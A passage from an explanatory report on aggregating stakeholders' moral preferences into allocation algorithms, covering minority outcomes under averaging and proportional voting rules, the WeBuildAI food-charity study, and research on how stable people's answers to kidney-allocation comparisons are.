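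His argument seems right against any claim that a car is ethical because it agrees with a survey. It has less force against a charity that asks its own volunteers and pantries how much driving is justified to serve a poorer neighbourhood. They are agreeing on terms for a shared project, so the charity can defend the result as their decision without claiming to have discovered a moral truth. That defence depends, however, on how the charity treats the people who were outvoted.

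### Minorities and strategic answers

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging people's weights does to a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, each with identical priorities inside the group. With two features, a group's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface, with one feature on each axis. Only the arrow's direction affects which option scores higher. Two arrows that point the same way always agree, and two that point in opposite directions never do. If differences between options are equally likely to lie in any direction, the two groups agree on a share of cases equal to

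agreement = 1 − angle / 180°

Under averaging, a minority wins fewer disputes than its size would warrant, even when everyone answers honestly, and its share of wins shrinks as the groups move further apart. In this model, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if the arrows are 90° apart, about 13% if they are 150° apart, and none if they are directly opposed. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority mostly shortens the combined arrow and barely turns it, and the arrow's length doesn't affect the decisions.

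Feffer and colleagues scaled each person's weights to the same overall length. The Moral Machine system averaged the weights without rescaling them, so decisive people, whose weights are larger, probably had more influence on the summary model than hesitant people.

Strategic answers make matters worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction so that the average exactly matches the majority's true priorities. If the minority is again 30% of the population, its best move is to report an arrow at right angles to the outcome, and the majority can cancel the pull by tilting its own report about 25° the other way. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever there is an equilibrium (a pair of reports that neither group would gain by changing), the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, there may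 be no equilibrium.

Group members don't have to conspire for this to happen. Each person needs to know only the direction of the current average and the sizes of the groups, though that is still a lot to know. The analysis also assumes that people report their weights directly. Someone answering a hundred pairwise comparisons would have to lie consistently to produce the same effect, which is harder but still possible for an organised group with a lot at stake.

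Participants can also manipulate the Borda rule. In the pantry example, the three supporters of A could answer their comparisons so that their models rank the pantries A, C, B. B's score would then drop from 7 to 4, C's would rise to 5, and A would win with 6.

Feffer and colleagues discuss several alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in their two-group model the majority still wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another method, random dictatorship, draws one person at random and applies that person's weights to everyone. It rewards honesty and gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of setting the rule. However, a single draw settles every case, and economists have long objected that this leaves too much to chance. A new draw for each case would give each group its proportional share of decisions over time, but similar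 cases would then get different answers purely by chance.

They also recommend that people discuss their differences before or alongside a vote, since no aggregation rule will reconcile conflicting values. Discussion could change what people want, or at least lead to a compromise that isn't among the listed options. It takes longer than a questionnaire, and people who still disagree afterwards will still need a rule.

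### Fair shares over a series of decisions

A single vote has to disappoint somebody, but a system that makes hundreds of decisions could let different groups win at different times. Simple majority voting does not do this. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) give the example of a 51% bloc whose members always vote together. The bloc wins every decision, and the other 49% can at most break ties.

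In one model, each voter approves one or more options in every round. The basic aim is that if 40% of the voters always have an option they all approve, they should be satisfied with at least 40% of the decisions. The guarantee covers any set of voters who agree, so no one has to name the groups in advance.

Suppose five people vote on where to send each of five donations. Three always approve the nearest pantry, two always approve the poorest, and the nearest pantry is never the poorest. Majority voting would send all five donations to the nearest pantry. Chandak and colleagues adapted three rules used to elect committees and parliaments, and each would send three donations to the nearest pantry and two to the poorest.

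**Sequential Phragmén** comes from an 1894 proposal for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision carries a load of 1, which the rule spreads over the people who approve it. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest load on any person as low as possible. The first donation goes to the nearest pantry, because the three people who approve it would carry 1/3 each, while the two who approve the poorest pantry would carry 1/2 each. A second donation to the nearest pantry would raise the three to 2/3, so the poorest pantry wins at 1/2. The third goes to the nearest pantry again. The fourth is a tie, and whichever side loses it gets the fifth.

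The **Method of Equal Shares** gives each voter the same budget and each decision a price, both set to 1 here. The three supporters of the nearest pantry pay 1/3 each for the first three donations, which uses up their budgets. The other two voters then pay for the last two. The shares are the same as before, but the minority has to wait until the fourth donation.

**Proportional Approval Voting** considers all the decisions together. Each voter's first approved decision adds 1 to the total score, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on. Because each further decision adds less, satisfying a voter who has had few approved decisions eventually adds more than satisfying one who has had many. In the example, a split of three to two scores 8.5, compared with 8.25 for four to one and about 6.85 for five to none.

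The rules differ in the information they require and in what they guarantee to a group that makes up a share α of the voters. In the table, β is the share of decisions on which the group agrees, and the guaranteed numbers of decisions are rounded down.

| Rule | Must know in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing about later decisions | At least one member, not always the same one, approves αβ of all decisions |
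| Method of Equal Shares | The number of decisions | If the group agrees every time, some single member approves at least α of the decisions |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Every decision and everyone's preferences | Some single member approves at least αβ of all decisions |

Sequential Phragmén suits a charity best because the charity does not know next month's donations. Proportional Approval Voting suits a package of issues decided on the same day. Chandak and colleagues tested it on anonymised ballots from recent elections in California and Colorado. The data from Shasta County, California, covered 41 voting districts with an average of 32 issues each. Compared with picking the most popular option on every issue, the rule spread satisfaction more equally among voters and lowered average satisfaction only slightly.

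They also tested virtual democracy on the Moral Machine data, using a learned model for each country as a voter. When the countries' models disagreed, the proportional rules gave much fairer outcomes than a single model trained on everyone's answers. Both tests were simulations on existing data, and no government or carmaker has to follow their results.

These rules give every decision equal weight, so a minority could receive its full share in small donations while the majority decides the large ones. They also make each decision depend on earlier ones. A pantry director would probably accept that it was another neighbourhood's turn, but few people would accept that a car hit one pedestrian rather than another because a different group of voters had got its way in the previous crash.

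### Proportional shares from a fixed rule

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) proved in *The End Justifies the Mean* that one fixed set of weights, applied to every case, can still give each group its share if the designer treats each person's weights as an arrow and averages the arrows' directions instead of the weights themselves. The **angular mean** is the arrow that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows, with each group counted according to its size.

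For two groups, the angular mean divides the arc between them according to their sizes, so it lies closer to the larger group. If a 30% minority is 150° from the majority, the angular mean is 45° from the majority, compared with about 19° for the ordinary average. The minority then wins 30% of the disputes between the two groups instead of 13%.

With more groups, the guarantee holds because Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of features, the angular mean is at most (1 − α) × 180° from any group with a share α of the voters. By the agreement formula above, such a group agrees with the rule's ordering on at least a share α of all pairs of options.

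The guarantee counts all pairs, including those on which everybody agrees, so it is weaker than it may appear. A 30% minority that is 90° from the majority already agrees with it on half of all pairs, so the minority could lose every dispute and still receive more than the guaranteed 30%. The guarantee helps this group only when it is more than 126° from the rule that would otherwise apply.

The proof also assumes that differences between options are equally likely to lie in any direction. The food charity's data may well violate this assumption, since poorer pantries tend to be farther from the donors. In the researchers' tests with less regular data, the angular mean remained proportional.

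Its shares hold only on average over time. If two opposed groups rank two pantries, only one group gets the order it wants. Baharav and colleagues proved that no fixed set of weights can guarantee exact proportionality within every batch of options, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow.

The angular mean was compared with other rules on learned weights from the Moral Machine, a kidney-allocation study and 412 Food Rescue. On the original data, the choice of rule made little difference. Under all five rules, even the least satisfied of the 19 food-charity participants agreed with roughly 58% of the orderings of pairs, about 11 times a proportional share of about 5%.

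The researchers created stronger disagreement by keeping only the two features in each dataset on which people's priorities differed most. The ordinary average gave the least satisfied person 0.3 of a proportional share in the kidney data and 0.4 in the Moral Machine data. The angular mean gave 3.3 and 1.9, and Borda gave 11 and 4.5. But when the researchers selected small groups with even sharper divisions, Borda often fell to about a proportional share or below, while the angular mean stayed well above that level.

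**Proportional Sequential Borda**, which fills a ranking from the top down, performed best in the two-feature data. It puts the Borda winner first, reduces the voting weight of the people who contributed most to that win, and repeats this for the next place. Because it adjusts voting weights after each place, it can guarantee each group its share within a single batch, up to rounding. However, it has no fixed feature weights, so a pantry director could not look up how many miles a point of poverty is worth. A designer can measure how much participants disagree before deciding whether to give up fixed weights. Doing so offered little benefit among the 19 people at the food charity.

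## What happened when a food charity's stakeholders built its allocation algorithm?

In 2018, dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue decided by hand where donations went, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100. Lee and colleagues found that 20% of the charity's recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. No one had planned this, but dispatchers often did what was convenient and tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. *Automating Food Drop* describes a similar skew in a programme where a manager matched truck drivers with food banks by hand.

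The charity wanted software to reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread donations more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance fairness against driving distance. Lee and colleagues proposed letting the charity's stakeholders decide. Their framework, WeBuildAI, is a virtual democracy that uses the Borda rule to rank possible recipients and leaves the final choice to a dispatcher.

### Who took part

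The work took a year and began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. They were the three employees who oversaw donation matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The recipient organisations ranged from a pantry serving 500 people a month to an after-school programme serving 20, and one was an animal shelter. Eight participants, four of them donors, dropped out early because their schedules or jobs changed, leaving 15 who completed all the individual sessions.

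Apart from the staff, participants had answered an email to the charity's contact list. All but one were white. Among the 16 who filled in an optional survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and the median household income was $62,500, compared with about $41,000 in the neighbourhoods that recipient organisations served. Lee and colleagues say the group reflected the city's volunteers and non-profit staff, and they planned to recruit more people from minorities in the next round.

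The clients who eat the food did not take part, and staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. The researchers' earlier interviews suggested that clients generally don't know where a pantry's food comes from, so they lacked experience of the delivery process. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Clients' unfamiliarity with deliveries is a fair reason not to ask them how far volunteers should drive, but a weaker reason not to ask them about need. They probably know more than most of the participants about whether, for example, a low income or the lack of a nearby grocery store makes it harder to eat well.

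### Two models of each person

The models used eight features, such as travel time and the neighbourhood's poverty rate. The researchers chose them from factors that the charity's stakeholders had raised in earlier interviews, keeping those that were mentioned most often and had reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organisation because participants might have used them to guess the clients' race, gender or age.

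In a one-hour session, each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated pairwise comparisons while thinking aloud, and the researchers fitted a weighted-sum model to each person's answers. At a later session, participants wrote an explicit rule by assigning points to each feature on paper, then tried it on a few comparisons and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. One volunteer, for example, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. Writing the rule led this volunteer to decide that size should not matter, and the new comparisons let them apply that decision consistently.

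The researchers ended up with 23 learned models and 15 explicit-rule models. They also tried neural networks, decision trees and curved functions, but the plain weighted sum predicted people's answers best. However, it has only one weight for size, so it could not represent the preference of several participants for medium-sized recipients over both small and large ones. The curved functions could, but they were slightly less accurate overall, most likely because there were too few answers to fit the extra weights.

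The 15 people who had both models then chose between them. Each had answered the same 50 new comparisons. A researcher showed each person their two models as graphs, without saying which was which, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the person's answer. Ten chose the learned model, and five chose the rule they had written.

For the 14 participants with complete test data, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the answers and the explicit rules 78%. Seven of the learned models scored 90% or more, but the lowest scored 56%, barely better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favoured the learned models. Many participants had retrained their models after writing their rules, so the models reflected their latest thinking, and the test used the same kind of question the models were trained on.

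R2, the director of a shelter and food pantry, was one of the five who chose their own rule. He chose it even though his learned model predicted 90% of his answers and his rule 76%, a difference of seven answers out of 50. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than from individual cases, and he didn't trust his own answers to the comparisons or the model built from them.

Accuracy measures how well a model reproduces a person's answers, so it is a good test only if the person stands by those answers. R2 didn't, so the higher score gave him no reason to change his mind. F3, a member of the charity's staff, faced a similar conflict but chose the learned model. Her rule favoured poor and low-income neighbourhoods, while her answers emphasised travel time because the comparisons made her think of day-to-day operations. She found the rule appealing as an ideal, but judged travel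 time and the date of the last donation most important in practice.

A designer who had kept the more accurate model for each person would have overruled R2. But a low accuracy score is still a reason to go back to the person and ask more questions, because Lee and colleagues noticed that the learned models tended to score badly when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently.

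### Voting weights and the dispatcher's screen

The researchers asked participants whether every group should have an equal say, first in a workshop with five of them and later in individual interviews. All but one thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the weights people proposed, used those averages to divide 100 votes among the groups, and split each group's votes equally within the group. The last column divides these shares among the 23 models.

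| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One employee's model therefore counts for about as much as five recipients' models. Participants gave the staff the largest share because the staff run the operation and know the whole system. Nearly all participants, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last. Donors have no part in the process once the food leaves the building.

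The staff's models put much more weight on travel time and the last donation than on anything else. The other groups tended to weight all the features about equally, apart from the recipient's size. Participants gave the staff nearly half the votes, which moved the combined rule towards the staff's two priorities and away from poverty, income and food access.

All 23 learned or written models had a vote, including those of the eight people who had left early. Lee and colleagues thought participants would have little opportunity to manipulate the result, because each model influences many unpredictable donations, each only indirectly. They acknowledged that only real use could test this.

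The researchers built the dispatcher's screen into the charity's existing database software. It listed the twelve highest-ranked organisations for each donation in about five seconds. Each entry showed the organisation's Borda score as a fraction of the highest possible score, which indicated how much the models agreed. It also showed how each stakeholder group ranked the organisation on average, and highlighted any feature on which the organisation was in the top 10%. A dispatcher could see, for instance, that volunteers ranked a pantry much higher than staff did, and that its neighbourhood was among the poorest.

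Almost all participants liked that a dispatcher would make the final choice. F3 pointed out that a computer would never know that people at one organisation love peaches and make peach pies. R2 liked the arrangement because the recommendations could limit a dispatcher's favouritism. Seven people wanted to see each group's first choice as well, because the top twelve recommendations often included none of these first choices.

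### A test on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm by simulation, so its choices did not affect real deliveries. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' recorded ones for 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018. The algorithm chose from 380 eligible recipients, skipping any that did not accept the type of food or would not be open for at least two hours before 6 pm.

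They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
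| Median neighbourhood poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median neighbourhood income | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poorer areas and shortened the trips. This is surprising because fairness and distance were supposed to conflict. The dispatchers, relying on memory, had probably often picked recipients that were neither especially needy nor especially close, which left room to improve both. A charity that had already removed such inefficiencies would find it harder to make donations fairer without lengthening trips.

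The simulated task was also easier than the dispatchers' work. The charity's records show where food went after someone had reached an organisation willing to take it, but the algorithm only had to name a recipient that was open and accepted that type of food. Some of the recipients it chose would presumably have refused the donation or lacked storage for it, and there might have been no volunteer for some trips. The real gains would probably have been smaller as a result.

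Evenness is also an incomplete measure of fairness. Choosing recipients at random spread donations more evenly than the algorithm did, with a Gini index of 32 against 42, but sent no extra food to poorer areas. The index counts donations per organisation regardless of size, so a perfectly even split would give the after-school programme with 20 children as many carloads as the pantry with 500 clients.

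The simulation also cannot show that participation caused the improvement. Two of the eight features record how recently and how often an organisation has received food, and any rule that uses them will tend to spread donations. An engineer could have written such a rule quickly without stakeholders' help, like the one in *Automating Food Drop* that picks the least-served food bank within a set detour. Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with such a rule. Any evidence that participation made a difference has to come from its effects on the people involved.

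### Trust and the staff's view of themselves

In the interviews, every participant said the charity's openness and concern for fairness had improved their view of the algorithm and the charity. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, several because they had seen how hard it was to choose between similar recipients. Four said they felt more motivated to take part in its work, for example by volunteering more. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions said he "wholeheartedly" trusted it after seeing how his models performed.

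The study had no comparison group, and its participants had volunteered and spent months with researchers who took their opinions seriously. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A charity that sent out a questionnaire link might not get the same effect.

When the researchers showed everyone the average model of each group, most people were reassured or interested, but one volunteer came to trust the charity less. V6, who was in her twenties, cared most about food access, income and poverty. She saw that the staff gave these little weight and concluded that they held different principles from hers. She also couldn't tell whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had. She still considered the algorithm fair because people had built it together, and she was glad that a human would oversee its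 decisions.

Her reaction doesn't mean the charity should have hidden the models, because she had learned something true about how its staff made decisions. She hoped they would see the difference too and reconsider. But a charity that publishes its priorities should expect some people to dislike them, and a survey that reports only average trust could obscure this.

The staff also discovered differences among themselves when they compared their models. Some favoured mid-sized organisations while others favoured large ones, and they disagreed about how much poverty, income and food access should count. Before the study, each employee had matched donations according to their own reading of the charity's mission, so a pantry's chance of receiving a donation had depended partly on who was working that day.

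Staff had also commonly assumed that volunteers would put short drives first, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and in some, recipients' needs counted as much as travel time. F2, another employee, wondered whether the charity had mostly been hearing from the volunteers who minded the driving. The charity could have used this finding without any algorithm, for instance by offering longer trips to volunteers willing to make them.

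### What the charity uses now

In 2019, Lee and colleagues said their next step was to use the system in the field. Kahng (2021) still presented this as a plan in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, a thesis that reprints the study. Procaccia (2026), another of the researchers, covered the models, the interface and the results on historical data in the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, but did not mention any use on real donations. It is unclear from these accounts whether the charity ever tried the algorithm on live donations, or why it might have decided against it.

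The charity does adopt researchers' software. According to *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, it followed an algorithm's recommendations on when to notify volunteers and when to intervene in a rescue, and its rescues became more efficient. *RescueLens* describes a language-model tool that the charity now uses to sort volunteers' feedback and suggest which donors and recipients to follow up with. Both tools help the staff pursue goals they already have, whereas the stakeholders' algorithm would have given outsiders a say in setting those goals. That may be harder for an organisation to accept, though no source gives this as the reason.

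The charity now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits to help choose recipients. It is part of the Food Rescue Hero software platform, and Food Rescue Hero lists it among the platform's updates for 2024. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to a partnership with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study, and another researcher, Jonathan Lynn. Together they identified the information that matters when choosing a recipient. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the type of food, then ranks the rest, favouring those that are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. A dispatcher makes the decision, as in the original design.

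The account does not mention stakeholders' models, votes or voting weights. The two ranking factors it names, distance and time since the last donation, closely match the two that the charity's staff weighted most heavily in the study. The features that V6 cared about most are missing. Food Rescue Hero says it would like to include data on food insecurity, but the available figures do not cover all the areas where its partner organisations work, so using them would help only some partners. That is a reasonable constraint for software that many charities share, but it means the tool can rank two equally distant pantries by how long they have waited and not by how poor their neighbourhoods are. Poverty can affect the choice between them only if the dispatcher happens to know about it.

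Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's models become part of the final algorithm, from mediated participation, in which an organisation uses people's input but keeps control of the design. Suggested Nonprofits appears to offer mediated participation at most. The research informed the choice of factors, but a pantry director has no model in the system and no vote they could change.

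The tool may still have made distribution fairer. The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says it has helped experienced staff send donations to newer or underserved organisations and made new employees easier to train. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, a director at Food Rescue Hero, writes that the quarter of sites with the fewest deliveries have doubled their count since the launch. She gives no starting numbers, dates or comparison group. Sites chosen for their unusually low counts would tend to rise somewhat anyway, and a site that went from one delivery to two would have doubled.

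## Do people give stable answers to moral questions?

The models of the food charity's stakeholders were meant to vote on donations long after the participants had finished answering comparisons. That makes sense only if a participant who saw the same two pantries again a week later would choose the same one. Most tools rely on this without checking it, because they present each question to each person only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, contrast this with psychology, where researchers normally report a survey's test-retest reliability, meaning how closely people's answers match when they take the survey again.

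A fitted model represents contradictory answers as a weak preference. Suppose a pantry director sees the same pair of pantries, A and B, ten times and chooses A eight times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit to those answers gives A a probability of 0.8, so A's utility is ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than B's. If she chooses each pantry five times, the difference is zero. The order of her answers has no effect, so the difference is also zero if she firmly chose A all five times in the first week and B all five times in the second, which matches neither her old view nor her new one.

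### Kidney decisions repeated over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies with online participants who had no personal stake in the decisions. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make these pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers participants who gave at least half of the 600 answers (19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second).

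The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer to the same pair of patients. Someone who never changes their answer scores 100%, and someone who splits evenly scores 50%. Average stability was 99% or higher on the three easy pairs in each study. On the three hard pairs, it was 90–95% in the first study and 86–88% in the second. Even for a person who scores 86% on a pair, two answers picked at random would differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

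Participants' answers were least stable on a pair from the second study. Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited seven years instead of five and could work 30 hours a week after the transplant instead of 10. Individual scores on the hard pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

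The best predictor of unstable answers was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and calculated how far apart the two patients' scores were for that person. The smaller the gap, the less stable the answers (a correlation of 0.43 on the hard pairs). This is partly circular, because the weights came from all of a person's answers, including the inconsistent ones, but a larger study, described below, fitted the weights only to pairs that were not repeated and found the same pattern. Carelessness doesn't explain the instability well, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one hard pair compared with 9.1 seconds for their other answers. Having many features to compare doesn't explain it either, since one easy pair differed on all five features and still had 99% stability.

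These results bear out the earlier worry about active elicitation, whose most informative questions are close calls.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often a person's models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same for a simulated person who always followed a fixed order of priorities.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
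|---|---|---|
| Sessions of the perfectly consistent simulated person | 88% | 89% |
| Sessions of the same real person | 81% | 80% |
| Different real people | 75% | 73% |

Even the simulated person's models disagreed on more than a tenth of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule precisely. Only the seven to nine percentage points of disagreement beyond that suggest real inconsistency. The table shows people agreeing with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, and the true difference is likely to be larger. The comparison between strangers used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which had more data and were probably steadier.

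### Slips and changes of rule

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with more people to investigate why answers change. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions. This time the patients had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

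To separate slips from changes of rule, the researchers measured the stability of people's models as well as their answers. They fitted a linear model to each session and calculated how far two sessions' models agreed beyond chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, the score is 0.6. Someone who makes random mistakes in applying a fixed rule should have unstable answers but fairly stable models, while someone who adopts a new rule should have models that increasingly differ.

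The researchers split participants at the median on each measure. By this split, 147 people were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Another 55 had unstable answers but stable models, and 49 had the reverse. A median split labels about half the participants unstable on each measure, however small the changes are, so the 153 are not a count of people who changed their moral views.

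The inconsistency of the 55 people with unstable answers but stable models looks most like noise. They considered many features and gave them much the same importance in every session. People with stable answers gradually relied more on whichever feature mattered most to them. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures gave the features considerably different importance from one session to the next, which could mean they were rethinking their priorities. But a model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers will change between sessions even if the person's priorities don't, so some of this apparent change may also be noise.

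Random slips should be as common after ten days as after two, but the effects of a changing rule should build up over time. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). In the group that was unstable on both measures, models trained on one session also made more errors the further ahead they had to predict, and this rise was clear in three of four tests. For models trained on the first session, however, the rise was smaller than the difference in errors between this group and the stable one. Some people's priorities seem to drift within two weeks, but most of the difficulty in predicting them was there from the start.

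When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A language model (GPT-2) trained on the pooled answers had a gap of five points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group.

No model could avoid all of these errors. If a person chooses one patient 80% of the time, even a model that always predicts that choice will be wrong 20% of the time. A low accuracy score can therefore result from the person's inconsistency as much as from flaws in the model.

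### How people explain their kidney decisions

A model can also fail because people don't reason in weighted sums. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. The interviewees discussed which features should count, then talked through three pairs of patients. The researchers took two of the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study because people had often changed their answers on those pairs. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

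Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said she couldn't rank the suffering of two children who lose a parent above the suffering of one. A linear model can't represent this view because it adds the same amount for each dependent. It must give the first dependent too little weight, give the second weight that these interviewees didn't, or both.

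Some people let one feature change the importance of another. Two said that a patient's dependents mattered only if the dependents were young, or if the patient was young enough to suggest that they were. Another compared the years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the years were close, ignoring small differences. A weighted sum can approximate a strict ranking of features by giving the first a very large weight, but then a tiny difference in years would decide the case.

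A linear model captures part of what people described. Several participants gave each patient points, with more points for the features they cared about most. When the interviewers presented five strategies, many participants said that weighing and adding up the features was closest to their own. They could say which features mattered more, but not exactly how much more.

A person who follows a threshold rule may appear inconsistent when a linear model is fitted to their answers, because no set of weights fits all of them. Asking the same question twice helps to distinguish this poor fit from real inconsistency, since someone who follows the rule will give the same answer both times.

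Four of the 20 people interviewed also revised an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Answers may also change when a description leaves something out and a person fills the gap differently on different days, even if the person's values stay the same.

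### Models closer to people's reasoning

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for thresholds. It first converts each feature into a score with a curve learned from the person's answers, then adds up the scores:

U = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

For someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents, the curve *h* rises between zero and one dependent and then stays flat. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two patients' totals into a probability, as before. If every curve is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model. In a more flexible version, the value of one feature can change the curves for the others.

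Cousins and colleagues derived this form from a few conditions on how people should choose. For example, swapping the positions of two patients should not affect the choice, and a person's preferences between A and B and between B and C should determine their preference between A and C. People sometimes violate both conditions. The researchers acknowledge that the model may therefore describe an idealised version of someone's reasoning, and that it is an open question whether an AI system should follow the ideal or the actual process.

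On Boerstler and colleagues' data, the new model predicted 90% of answers in both studies, while an ordinary linear classifier predicted 90% in the first and 89% in the second. The difference was larger for five simulated people programmed with rules from the interviews, where the new model predicted 89% of answers and the linear classifier 85%. One simulated person gave a patient one point for having any dependents and one point for waiting more than six years, with some random noise added. The new model's learned curves recovered both thresholds, which the linear model could not show.

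The curves also revealed more about a real participant whose choices were hard to predict. The new model predicted those choices correctly 78% of the time and the linear one 76%. According to the curves, whether a patient had one dependent or none mattered far more to this person than whether the patient had two or one, and years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependents.

The two models are almost equally accurate on real people, so a designer has little reason to switch for accuracy. A better reason is that a person could look at the curves and either recognise their own reasoning or object to it. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can do this. Their model also gives each person one fixed rule, so it doesn't help with someone whose rule changes.

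### What should a tool do about changed answers?

If people have settled preferences but sometimes slip, the obvious remedy is to ask them again. If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will match their usual choice about 95% of the time. The questions should be spread over several days, because three answers given in the same bad mood may share the same error. Asking three times triples the work, however, and helps little when people are nearly split. For someone who chooses A 60% of the time, the majority of three matches their usual choice only about 65% of the time.

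At the food charity, each employee's model had about 15 of the 100 votes, so one employee who answered unusually one day could have influenced many donations. Asking those employees to repeat a few close comparisons would have taken little effort.

If people are learning what they think, averaging their answers is the wrong remedy, because it mixes a considered view with the one it replaced. The interviewees who changed their minds while giving reasons seem to have been learning, and so does the food charity's volunteer who decided, after writing a rule, that an organisation's size should not matter. The participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired and looked for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone, even when they collect them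 over many days. Researchers could find out by asking again after a long rest, when tiredness should have passed but a considered change should remain.

A tool can also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. In a similar exercise, *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their written preferences for how AI models should behave, about 22 months after they wrote them, and let them edit the text. Of these people, 92% agreed that the text still represented their views. Agreeing with one's own earlier statement is much easier than reaching the same judgement again without seeing it, so this result doesn't contradict the kidney studies. People may also accept old text because editing it takes effort. Showing people both of their conflicting answers avoids favouring the old one.

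Even a lasting change may not come from reflection. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), changes in moral views after short chatbot conversations were still present about two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. A tool that automatically gives the latest answers more weight would adopt such changes too, so it makes sense to ask people why their view changed before updating their model.

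The remaining possibility is that people have no settled preference. This can't be true of moral judgement in general, since the easy pairs had a stability of 99% or more, but it is plausible for some close calls, especially among people who split their answers almost evenly. These people may be indifferent, or torn between priorities they cannot rank, and a series of forced choices doesn't distinguish the two. More repetitions would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

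For these cases, people probably need to deliberate before a tool records their answer. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys, or having a group discuss the issues as a citizens' assembly does. They interviewed each participant only once, so their study doesn't show whether people give steadier answers after talking through their reasons. If someone is still undecided after deliberating, the tool should record that instead of basing a weight on an arbitrary choice. Boerstler and colleagues add that even when a participant is indifferent between two patients, the patients still care who gets the kidney.

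## What do choices between two cases fail to capture?

Even people with settled opinions may be unable to express them by choosing between two pantries. A volunteer at the food charity might want poor neighbourhoods to receive half of all donations. To say whether tonight's bread should go to a poor neighbourhood or a richer one, the volunteer would need to know where the other donations are going, and that information isn't in the question.

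### Values about the whole rule

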